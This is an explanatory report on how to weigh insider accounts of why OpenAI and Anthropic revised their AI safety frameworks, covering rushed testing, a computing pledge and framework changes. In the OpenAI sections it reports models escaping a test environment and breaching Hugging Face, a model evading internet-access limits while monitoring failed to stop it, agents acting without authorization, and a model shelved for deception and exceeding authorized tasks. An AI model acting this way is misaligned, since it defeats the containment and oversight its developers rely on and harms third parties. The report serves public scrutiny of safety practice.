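# Insider accounts of why AI companies changed their safety policies

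## Safety frameworks and what insiders can know about their revision

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published policies on how they will keep those systems from causing a catastrophe. They have also revised those policies, in some cases several times. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each loosened or missed promises and publicly explained why. This stated rationale may or may not match the motive, the decision-makers' actual reason. Most of what outsiders know about motive comes from insider accounts, which are statements about a company's conduct or reasons by people who work or worked there.

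Outsiders depend on insider accounts because companies disclose little else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that the industry is systemically opaque in key areas, and named whistleblower protection and outside testing among the main ways to check companies' claims about their own safety.

### What a framework contains and who can rewrite it

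A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counts twelve companies with such a policy.

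Most frameworks work as if-then rules. The company defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would be dangerous without more protection, and tests how close new models come to it. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards working before continuing. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The matching safeguards include filters for dangerous requests, tighter access, and security against theft of the model.

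The second version of OpenAI's framework sets two levels of capability. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability brings a new kind of danger without ready precedent, and OpenAI needs safeguards while still developing it. Testers try to draw out the most that an attacker could get, using the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses, but OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound. Time matters so much in disputes about testing because when hurried testers fail to draw out an ability, their results look the same as if the model lacked it.

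The most consequential clause is the pause commitment, a promise not to train or release a model until adequate safeguards exist. Anthropic made one in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. METR found that nine of the twelve companies had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development.

The people who apply these rules can also change them. At OpenAI, testers compile a report, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews it and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same process. Anthropic calls its policy "voluntary". Its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessments and propose changes to the policy. The board approves these changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit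 Trust, a body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

Law has begun to limit companies' freedom to revise their frameworks, though not by much. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and comply with it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But the companies still write the frameworks themselves, and they don't have to show that the justification they publish was their motive. OpenAI now keeps a separate document for its legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond them.

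Loose wording makes it hard to tell when a company has broken its own rules. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the scores measure written policies rather than conduct. The study also found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. An employee who reports a broken promise may therefore be describing conduct that violates the policy's spirit but is permitted by its wording.

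### Revisions and reported departures

- September 2023: Anthropic published the first RSP.
- December 2023: OpenAI published the first Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Unnamed sources told Fortune that OpenAI had never delivered the computing power it pledged to a safety team in 2023.
- July 2024: The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week.
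- October 2024: Anthropic published version 2.0 and admitted small departures from version 1.0.
- April 2025: The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers had days for work that once took months.
- April 2025: OpenAI published version 2, and stopped evaluating models for persuasion, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted.
- May 2025: Anthropic, in version 2.2, dropped sophisticated insiders from the thieves its current security standard had to stop.
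- February 2026: Anthropic, in version 3.0, gave up its unilateral pause commitment.
- July 2026: Anthropic, in version 3.4, cut the guaranteed readership of its unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.
- August 2026: OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its Astra model neared the Critical level for cyberattacks, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).
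- September 2026: OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its first model at that level, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

Some revisions strengthen oversight. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Accounts of the same revision can also differ considerably. OpenAI announced a sharper focus and stronger requirements in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Fortune (2025) stressed that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk.

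Both descriptions are partly right. The old ceiling applied to risk after safeguards, while the 2025 levels describe capability before safeguards, so part of the change is in what is being measured. The clause about rivals is also narrower than Fortune's summary. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards only if it had rigorously confirmed the rival's release, judged that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, announced the adjustment, and stayed more protective than the rival. Still, it was a new exception that competitors' behavior could trigger. The fact that OpenAI rewrote the framework in 2026 is weak evidence of a change of heart, because the company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The contents of the rewrite would be more informative.

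### Event, pressure and cause

An insider can make three kinds of claims about a revision. The first is that something happened, such as testing taking a week or a team losing its budget. The second is that people felt pressure, for example to match a competitor's launch. The third and most ambitious is that this pressure led the company to change its policy. News stories and their readers often confuse these claims, especially when the dates are close.

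A hypothetical company's safety framework requires a two-month laboratory study before every major release, to learn whether the model helps novices with dangerous biology. In March, a tester tells a reporter that her team had planned four weeks of safety tests on the new model but got one, and that her manager talked about a competitor's launch every day. In April, the company deletes the study requirement from its framework. The obvious interpretation is that the company was in a hurry and removed the requirement because it slowed releases.

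But suppose the safety committee had voted to drop the study the previous November, before anyone had set a launch date, because three studies in a row had agreed with a cheap automated test. Suppose also that the lawyers then spent five months on the new text. Everything the tester reported would still be true, including the pressure, but the company would have changed the policy anyway.

Whether pressure caused the change depends on whether the company would have made it in this form and at this time without the pressure. A week of testing is compatible with either answer. So, to a degree, are the committee's minutes, since a member could have voted in November with next spring's launch in mind. Pressure might also have been one of two sufficient reasons, or it might only have brought forward a change that was already coming. A stated rationale can therefore be sincere and still incomplete.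 How much any account should change an outsider's view depends on how much more likely that account would be under one explanation than under the other.

### Kinds of account

A reporter who publishes an anonymous leak usually knows the source's name and job, but readers see only a phrase like "people familiar with the matter". Readers also cannot tell whether three sources each saw what they describe or all heard it from the same colleague. Leaks can come while a decision is still open. The source risks losing a job but faces no public consequences for a mistake.

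A signed resignation statement includes a name and job title, so others can check what the writer worked on. But the writer may be angry or about to join a rival. Open letters spread the risk of speaking out over many signatories but are less precise, because a group can more easily agree on a general complaint than on what happened in a particular week.

Witnesses who lie under oath can be prosecuted for perjury, and their testimony comes with cross-examination and often with internal documents. But lawyers choose questions that help their clients, so testimony can leave gaps. An executive giving an interview can describe the decision from the inside, but chooses when to speak and often who conducts the interview. In a self-report, a company publicly admits that it did not follow its own policy. The company can draw on its full records, but it chooses which lapses to include.

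### Four questions for each case

The same questions apply to every account, whatever its form:

1. How could the speaker know?
2. What did the speaker stand to gain or lose?
3. What was the speaker forbidden to say?
4. What independent record agrees?

The legal idea of a statement against interest is useful here. People seldom say things that damage themselves unless they believe them, so a chief executive's concession that competition drove a policy change is better evidence than a rival's allegation of the same thing. But it can be hard to tell what the speaker's interest was, because a small confession can earn a reputation for candor or help to justify a looser rule. Anthropic (2026), for example, disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late while announcing a policy that extended the testing interval from three months to six. The admission is good evidence that the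 tests were late, but much weaker evidence that nothing worse happened.

Former employees who describe an event without explaining it may know the reason but be barred by contract from giving it. The exit agreement a person signs on leaving a company may contain a nondisparagement clause, which forbids criticism even when it reveals no secret. Ordinary confidentiality duties also continue after the person leaves. A former employee may feel free to say that tests were short but not why, because the reason is in a confidential launch plan.

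Independent records are better evidence of what happened and what a policy said than of why a company changed it. Anthropic posts dated versions of its policy, some with marked-up comparisons, and OpenAI appended a change log to version 2 of its framework, so anyone can check whether a promise was in force on the day an insider says the company broke it. Stelling and colleagues point out that without change logs and justifications, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening, but a justification is still the company's own account. Dated internal messages would reveal more about motive, but they rarely become public except in lawsuits.

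A tester knows first-hand when the model arrived, which tests the team skipped and how often the launch date moved, but the policy decision happens elsewhere. At OpenAI, an employee may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material, but not of the leadership's discussion. At Anthropic, several hundred people may read a full risk report without having attended the board meeting that changed the rules for writing it. A tester's account of motive is therefore usually an inference from timing and from what managers said, though it may well be a good one.

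Executives were at the meeting where the decision was made, but they also have to defend it to investors, regulators, possible plaintiffs and the safety researchers they hope to hire. This encourages them to give a rationale that is true but leaves out the embarrassing reasons. The omission may not be deliberate, since people who reach a decision for several reasons tend to remember the respectable ones.

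Between the two groups are a few people who draft the policy, sit on the advisory group or hold a post like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. They hear the arguments as colleagues make them, and some later leave. They also have a stake, since many will have defended the policy in public or still own shares. But a specific account from one of them that matches a dated document is probably the best evidence of motive an outsider can get.

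## Reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI staff complained to reporters about haste in 2024, 2025 and 2026. In the first two years, they said that safety testing of the models GPT-4o and o3 took much less time than before or than planned. In 2026, they complained about unreleased models that escaped from a test environment. OpenAI has conceded much of what its staff described, and the disagreement is mostly over whether the shorter tests were good enough. It is a separate question whether the same haste explains why OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in April 2025.

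### GPT-4o and the single week

In the summer of 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as helping users with bioweapons or cyberattacks. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was its first big chance to apply its five-month-old Preparedness Framework. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees.

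Three people told the Post that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risk because OpenAI's leaders had already set a launch date. All three asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, and the Post identified them only as people familiar with the matter. They also said that before testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a party celebrating the new model at one of its San Francisco offices. One source complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and added, "We basically failed at the process."

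The early invitation to the launch party is weaker evidence of careless testing than it sounds, though it became the most repeated detail of the story. Companies book celebrations early, and the employees themselves expected the model to pass, so the invitation could have come before either a careful test or a careless one. The launch date matters more, because when leaders set it before testers have the model, they limit how long the tests can last.

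Besides its anonymous sources, the Post cited two named former employees. William Saunders, a research engineer, had described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, but he resigned in February, before the GPT-4o tests. Jan Leike resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was still at OpenAI during the test week, but he led a different team, which worked on the dangers of far more advanced AI. Their remarks make it more plausible that OpenAI habitually rushed safety work, but they aren't evidence about the GPT-4o test week itself.

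The fullest account came from a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously. He confirmed that the evaluations took a single week, which he called sufficient, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". He said he had seen in April that time would be short and had spoken to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team then rehearsed for a few weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could start as soon as the model arrived. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to review the results.

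Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, denied that the company had cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had put its teams under stress. She said it had run extensive internal and external tests, had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future. The representative was blunter about the schedule, saying, "This (was) just not the best way to do it."

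Both sides agree that the tests took a week and that the schedule was tight. The representative's admission deserves the most weight on that point, since his own team ran the tests and he gained little by calling the schedule a mistake. His assurance that a week was enough deserves less, because he was judging his own team's work. The fallback plan partly supports each side. The tests were more than a formality, since bad results could have changed which model OpenAI released. But OpenAI would have released some version of GPT-4o on schedule whatever the testers found. The plan also depended on the testers noticing a problem within the week, and on an advisory group that had little time to read the results.

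None of the Post's sources said whether a longer test would have found anything. The Wall Street Journal later reported that, after the launch, OpenAI found GPT-4o exceeded an internal standard on persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. This is the kind of miss that hurried testing would produce. However, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, published in August 2024, rated the model borderline "medium" for persuasion, and the framework at the time allowed the release of models rated medium or lower. The first assessment may have been too low and the corrected one still within the limit. In that case, the hurry led to an error but not to the release of a model that OpenAI's rules prohibited.

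The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* offered another interpretation of management's attitude, that OpenAI's leaders may have thought fears about current models were exaggerated. On that view, they gave the tests a week because they did not expect a longer test to find anything, and competition need not have been a factor. The employees' own expectation that GPT-4o would pass fits this interpretation rather well. OpenAI's spending on evaluators and its decision to delay the model's voice feature until the autumn for more safety work fit it less well.

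### o3 and the comparison with GPT-4

Held had promised more time for testing, but eleven months after the GPT-4o launch, the Financial Times reported that the time had shrunk again. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, eight people familiar with the process told the newspaper that testers had just days to evaluate the new o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. They also described less thorough work and too few resources, and said OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep up with competitors like Meta, Google and xAI.

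One of the eight was working on the tests of o3. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes this person as saying, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," and adding, "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." This person saw how long the tests were, but was inferring that demand was the managers' reason for hurrying.

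Another source said that testers of GPT-4 had found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. A test of a few days would probably miss capabilities that take that long to find. GPT-4 is an imperfect comparison, though, because OpenAI tested it before the Preparedness Framework existed, and the testers presumably had to invent many of their methods along the way. They may have spent some of the two months working out what to look for, which later testers would not need to repeat.

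The complaints also concerned which tests OpenAI ran. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse by building specialized versions of its models, for example by training a model further on biological data to see how much it could then help someone make a weapon. This extra training, called fine-tuning, imitates what a determined attacker might do. It is slow and expensive because it takes custom datasets and outside experts. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done it only with older and less capable models. The Decoder compared this with OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model, and found only a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o on one biological task, with nothing comparable for newer models. This is better evidence than an anonymous complaint because anyone can check the report.

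A former technical employee also objected to testing "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that OpenAI goes on developing, and called it bad practice to test one version and release another. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, but only OpenAI has both versions to compare. The difference would hardly matter if OpenAI had only done a little more training in tone or formatting, but it might matter a great deal if OpenAI had added a new set of tools.

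OpenAI responded to the main charge by saying that automated tests had made its process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no agreed standard requires fine-tuning, and said that it followed best practices and documented them openly. It did not deny that the tests had become shorter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that no law required the companies to tell the public what their models could do. That was broadly true in the United States at the time, so the argument had to rely on leaks and on what OpenAI chose to publish in its safety reports.

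How far this breaks the 2024 promise depends on what OpenAI meant by it. Held had spoken of time, and the sources said o3 did not get more of it. If OpenAI meant thoroughness, it could in principle have used automation to keep the promise in fewer days. But the sources said testing had become less thorough, and Heidecke, in claiming a "good balance", conceded that OpenAI was trading thoroughness against speed.

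### The April 2025 framework revision

Days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which dropped persuasion as a tracked risk category and added the clause about rivals' releases. People who read both that week could easily conclude that the rush the testers had described also led to these changes.

The sources did not say that the pressure to hurry changed OpenAI's safety policy. Their remarks were published before the new framework and covered how long the o3 tests lasted, which tests OpenAI skipped and why managers were in a hurry. The pressure may have changed the policy, but that claim needs its own evidence, which differs from one policy change to the next.

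The evidence that competition influenced the move to automated testing is fairly good, and part of it comes from OpenAI. In announcing the revision, the company said that it had built automated evaluations that could keep up with a faster release schedule, and that experts would still make deeper checks on whether those evaluations measured the right thing. OpenAI took the faster schedule as given, and the Financial Times's sources attributed it to competition. Competition therefore seems to have shaped this part of the framework, if only by setting the pace that the new methods had to match. OpenAI would dispute the implication that the tests got worse as a result.

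The rival clause is explicitly about competitors, so no insider account is needed to connect it with competition. The complaints about o3 are almost no help in explaining it, because the testers objected to the time allowed before release, while the clause concerns the safeguards on a released model. A company could give its testers six months and still want such a clause, or rush every test and never invoke it.

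OpenAI said that it would deal with persuasion outside the framework, through other rules such as its limits on using its products for political campaigning. There is also a suspicion that it dropped the category to remove a likely obstacle to later releases, because persuasion was where GPT-4o had come closest to the framework's risk limits. The complaints about o3 do not help settle the question, since they concerned biological and security risks.

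The timing is not strong evidence either. A few rushed days of testing in the spring of 2025 are unlikely to have led to rewritten rules that appeared the same month, but a general pressure to ship, lasting a year or more, could have influenced both the testing schedule and the rules. As an illustration, suppose the chance of hearing such complaints from testers was 90% if OpenAI rewrote its rules mainly to move faster, and perhaps 70% if it rewrote them mainly to tidy them up, because it was releasing models quickly in any case. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, which would move someone from even odds between the two explanations to only about 56% for the first.

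OpenAI said that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a former head of its preparedness work, was closely involved in preparing the new framework. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported his departure from that post as the latest of several changes at the top of OpenAI's safety teams. Another of the framework's drafters spoke publicly a year and a half later.

### The Hugging Face breach and Robinson's resignation

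In 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff told Wired that a rush to ship led to the escape. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the breakout went on for months before anyone caught it.

The complaints about GPT-4o and o3 were about how long testers had to examine a model before release, whereas the breach was a failure to contain and monitor models during research, before any customer had them. Haste could still have contributed, for example if engineers put off monitoring work because the next launch took priority. But a failure that lasts for months is hard to blame on any one deadline. It looks more like a constant shortage of attention, or a mistake that nobody was in a position to notice. Anthropic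 has also admitted to accidentally switching off some of its own safeguards through a configuration error. Such mistakes can happen without a launch deadline, though a company in a hurry will probably make more of them and find them later.

David Robinson made the complaint under his own name on October 3, 2026, in an essay for The Atlantic explaining why he had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led transparency work on the company's safety team and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. These reports tell the public how OpenAI tested a model and what it found. He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to two Chinese accounts of the essay, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) and 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. These roles probably gave him a better view than almost anyone outside the company's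 leadership of how the tests went and why the rules were written as they were.

Robinson criticized how OpenAI works, writing that it has "thrived by trial and error", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The company calls this iterative deployment, in which it releases a product, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Robinson argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow with the models. He therefore wanted the companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping airplanes or reactors safe.

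Robinson cited two recent examples from OpenAI. The first was the Hugging Face breach. The second came after OpenAI had tightened its security, when a model in training got around its limits on internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to stop the model automatically as designed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later, according to 华尔街见闻. OpenAI had reported this failure itself. Robinson also quoted Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September. Christiano had written of a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson argued that if Christiano was right, the time for trial and error was over, because there might be no second attempt.

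Robinson's most relevant comment on motive is about why he left. He wrote that perhaps he should have stayed to fight for changes, but Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely got to think about large reforms, let alone carry them out. This effect of haste is less obvious than the one in the 2024 and 2025 stories. Even if nobody orders a shorter test or a weaker rule, people are too busy with the next launch to propose anything better, and the existing practice continues while the models improve. A leaked memo or a change log would not reveal this, so the account has to come from someone who was there, as Robinson was.

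Robinson's account does not explain why he and the other drafters removed persuasion from the framework in the April 2025 revision, or who wanted the clause about rivals. He argued that the debate should go beyond "specific rules or new laws", and if he thinks the rules are not the main problem, he has little reason to explain how one of them was written. He may also owe OpenAI confidentiality about internal discussions. His complaint about sprinting from one launch to the next is evidence only about the conditions in which they drafted the framework.

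Robinson's critics focused on his wealth. Commenters on the programming forum Hacker News complained that people leave AI companies over their conscience only after their shares have made them rich. Others wanted such writers to disclose how much stock they held and had sold, and some suspected the essay was publicity for a future OpenAI public offering. Robinson had acknowledged in the essay that he had hired a PR firm, but insisted that the decision to speak was his alone. According to 凤凰网, his defenders replied that people without money in America hardly dare to speak and that wealth does not make a statement false.

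The objection about Robinson's shares is fairly weak. If he still holds OpenAI stock, an essay that invites stricter regulation works against his financial interest. If he has sold it, he has little financial stake either way. His money helps explain why he could afford to speak, but not whether he was right. The PR firm matters somewhat more, because it shows that he planned for an audience, and people who do that tend to choose their most striking examples. But he had spent years vouching for OpenAI's launches in its reports, so his criticism also reflects on his own work. He also praised his former colleagues as smart and hardworking. As late as September 10, according to 华尔街见闻, he was advertising on X for someone to edit OpenAI's safety reports, which suggests he had not been planning to leave for long.

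OpenAI did not dispute Robinson's facts. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company was strengthening security in its research and testing environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring to catch worrying behavior earlier in training. "[W]e pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," he said. Pusateri addressed the breach and the failed shutdown, but not Robinson's complaint that staff had no time to think about larger changes. Outsiders could, however, check his claim about holding back models.

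### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A few days before Robinson's essay, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI had also stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

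OpenAI's cancellation of a flagship model a few weeks before its release is the strongest evidence against the view that the company will ship whatever the tests show. Cancelling so late costs money and embarrasses the company, and a management that treated testing as a formality would not have done it. The Next Web reported that in early August OpenAI also slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's ability in cyberattacks reached the company's own critical threshold. But that same summer it broke up the team responsible for such assessments, a decision that is the subject of a separate dispute. OpenAI has also accepted the running costs of its new monitoring, which Constantin estimated adds about 20% in computing overhead.

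The decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI weighed launch dates against test results in earlier years, when few people were watching. By September 2026 the Hugging Face breach had happened, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 institutions about agents acting without authorization. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman had backed the idea. In the week of the cancellation, AI executives were in Washington to sign a safety pledge with President Trump. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would then have been reckless commercially as well as morally, so OpenAI had a self-interested reason to cancel as well as a safety reason. It faced no comparable pressures in May 2024.

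The cancellation also does not contradict Robinson, who complained about the level of care between launches. A company can stop a model that fails its tests and still be too busy to improve the tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026), so the gap lasted only weeks. That month, OpenAI also wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It would help to know how long testers had with GPT-6.2, because the pressure to make up for a lost launch would have fallen on them.

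### Reasons for a shorter test besides commercial pressure

Testing can also take less time because the tools are faster. Suppose a model has a hidden dangerous ability that testers are equally likely to find on any given day. If finding it takes 60 days on average, the chance of finding it within T days is 1 − e^(−T/60). Testers would find it about 95% of the time in six months and about 11% of the time in one week. If automation made the search ten times faster, they would find it in a week about 69% of the time. The search would have to be about 26 times faster for a one-week test to match the six-month test.

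Real discoveries don't come at a constant rate, so the percentages are rough, but they are still useful for comparison. A 26-fold gain is plausible for some tests, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and grade the answers, which would once have taken experts months. Such a gain is hard to imagine for others. A study in which untrained people try to follow a model's advice in a laboratory takes as long as the laboratory work. Fine-tuning a model on biological data is also slow, and the Financial Times's sources said OpenAI had not done this test on its newer models. If automation fully explained the shorter schedule, OpenAI would probably have kept the slow tests alongside the fast ones.

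Another innocent explanation is that newer models differ less from their predecessors than GPT-4, which was a new generation, did from its own. A model that has had only a few more weeks of training than its predecessor may need only a check on what is new. This defense depends on the size of the change, which OpenAI measures for every launch. It is weakest when the company advertises the model as a large advance.

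The explanations lead to different expectations about when tests should be short:

| Explanation | When tests should be short | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial deadline | When a launch date or a rival's release is near | Dated launch plans, and the day testers received the model |
| Better tools | Whenever the tools are ready, with or without a deadline | Old and new tests run on the same model, with what each found |
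| Smaller updates | When the model differs little from one already tested | Scores of the new model beside those of its predecessor |
| Low expectation of danger | When managers regard the model as safe, even with no launch near | Written forecasts from before testing, compared with the results |

The public record suggests that GPT-4o's safety testing was short because of the launch deadline, not automation. OpenAI's leaders had already set the date, which left testers one week after they received the model, and they had rehearsed so that they could start at once. They needed human evaluators in several cities, which does not sound like automation, and an OpenAI representative said the team did not want to repeat the process. There is less public evidence about o3. OpenAI attributed the shorter testing to automation, while the sources attributed it to competition. Both may be true, since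 a company under pressure to ship has good reason to invest in faster tests.

Running OpenAI's current automated tests on the original GPT-4 would do more than further interviews to settle whether short testing schedules are adequate. OpenAI could publish how long the tests take to find the abilities that its testers discovered two months into the work. If the tests find them within a few days, the case for a short schedule is much stronger than its critics allow. If the tests miss those abilities, the people who called the o3 schedule reckless had a point, whatever the reason for the hurry. Problems that OpenAI found in its models after release would provide a second check, if it also published which pre-release tests could have caught them and how many days those tests had.

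## OpenAI's computing pledge and Preparedness team: two disputed accounts

OpenAI conceded most of what its staff told reporters about short safety tests, but it has rejected two other reports about its safety work. In 2024 insiders said the company had not delivered computing power it had publicly promised, and in 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. In both disputes the two sides agree on more of the facts than the headlines suggest, and they disagree mostly about what a few words meant.

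### The wording of the pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment, and they gave themselves four years. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human safety researcher and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

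"Secured to date" most naturally refers to the fixed amount of chips and cloud contracts that OpenAI already had in July 2023, but many people understood the pledge to cover more. When Leike appeared on the podcast 80,000 Hours that August, the host said in his introduction that OpenAI would be giving the project over 20% of its computational resources. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases. The difference between these readings grows every year if OpenAI keeps buying chips.

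OpenAI also gave no schedule, so it could have provided the computing power evenly or kept most of it for the end. Waiting would have suited the research plan, because nobody can run thousands of copies of an automated researcher before building one. It would also have meant that nobody could prove a breach for three years.

OpenAI was clearer about who would get the computing power. It promised the power to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and expected many other teams to contribute. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike similarly described the 20% as going "to this effort" and then, more broadly, to alignment work. So OpenAI never promised the team all of it. But it also wrote that the team's work was in addition to existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, including misuse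 and bias. On that wording, a better filter for ChatGPT would not count toward the 20%.

### Leike's resignation and the refused requests

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

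Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...*, gave a more detailed account based on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI had never given the team anything close to 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller share through the regular budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, the company's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said Mira Murati and others helped make the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

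Members of a research team know how many chips they have and how often managers turn down their requests, so this part of the account is strong. It also agrees with Leike's signed complaint that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not answer Kahn's questions. The sources were less certain about what OpenAI owed the team. One said the company had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Leike did not write that OpenAI had broken the pledge.

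Almost two years later, in April 2026, a New Yorker investigation summarized by Tech Brew reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. Old chips do much less work than new ones, so a share counted in chips would overstate the computing power the team had. The figure is damning if OpenAI meant to provide the computing power evenly over time. But it also matches what Kahn's source had imagined for the early years of a schedule that left most of the computing power until the end.

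The New Yorker drew on internal documents, including memos by Sutskever, one of which began with a list of what he saw as patterns in Sam Altman's behavior. The first item was "Lying". Yet when Sutskever left in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence that was safe and beneficial. His complaint was about Altman rather than the computing pledge, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that someone who leaves politely was satisfied.

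### OpenAI's answers

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and promised to match safety work to "the stakes of each new model". They did not discuss the 20%. In July 2024 a group of US senators asked, in the *Letter to OpenAI* from the office of Senator Schatz, what steps the company was taking to keep the pledge or, if it was not keeping it, what percentage it was spending on safety research.

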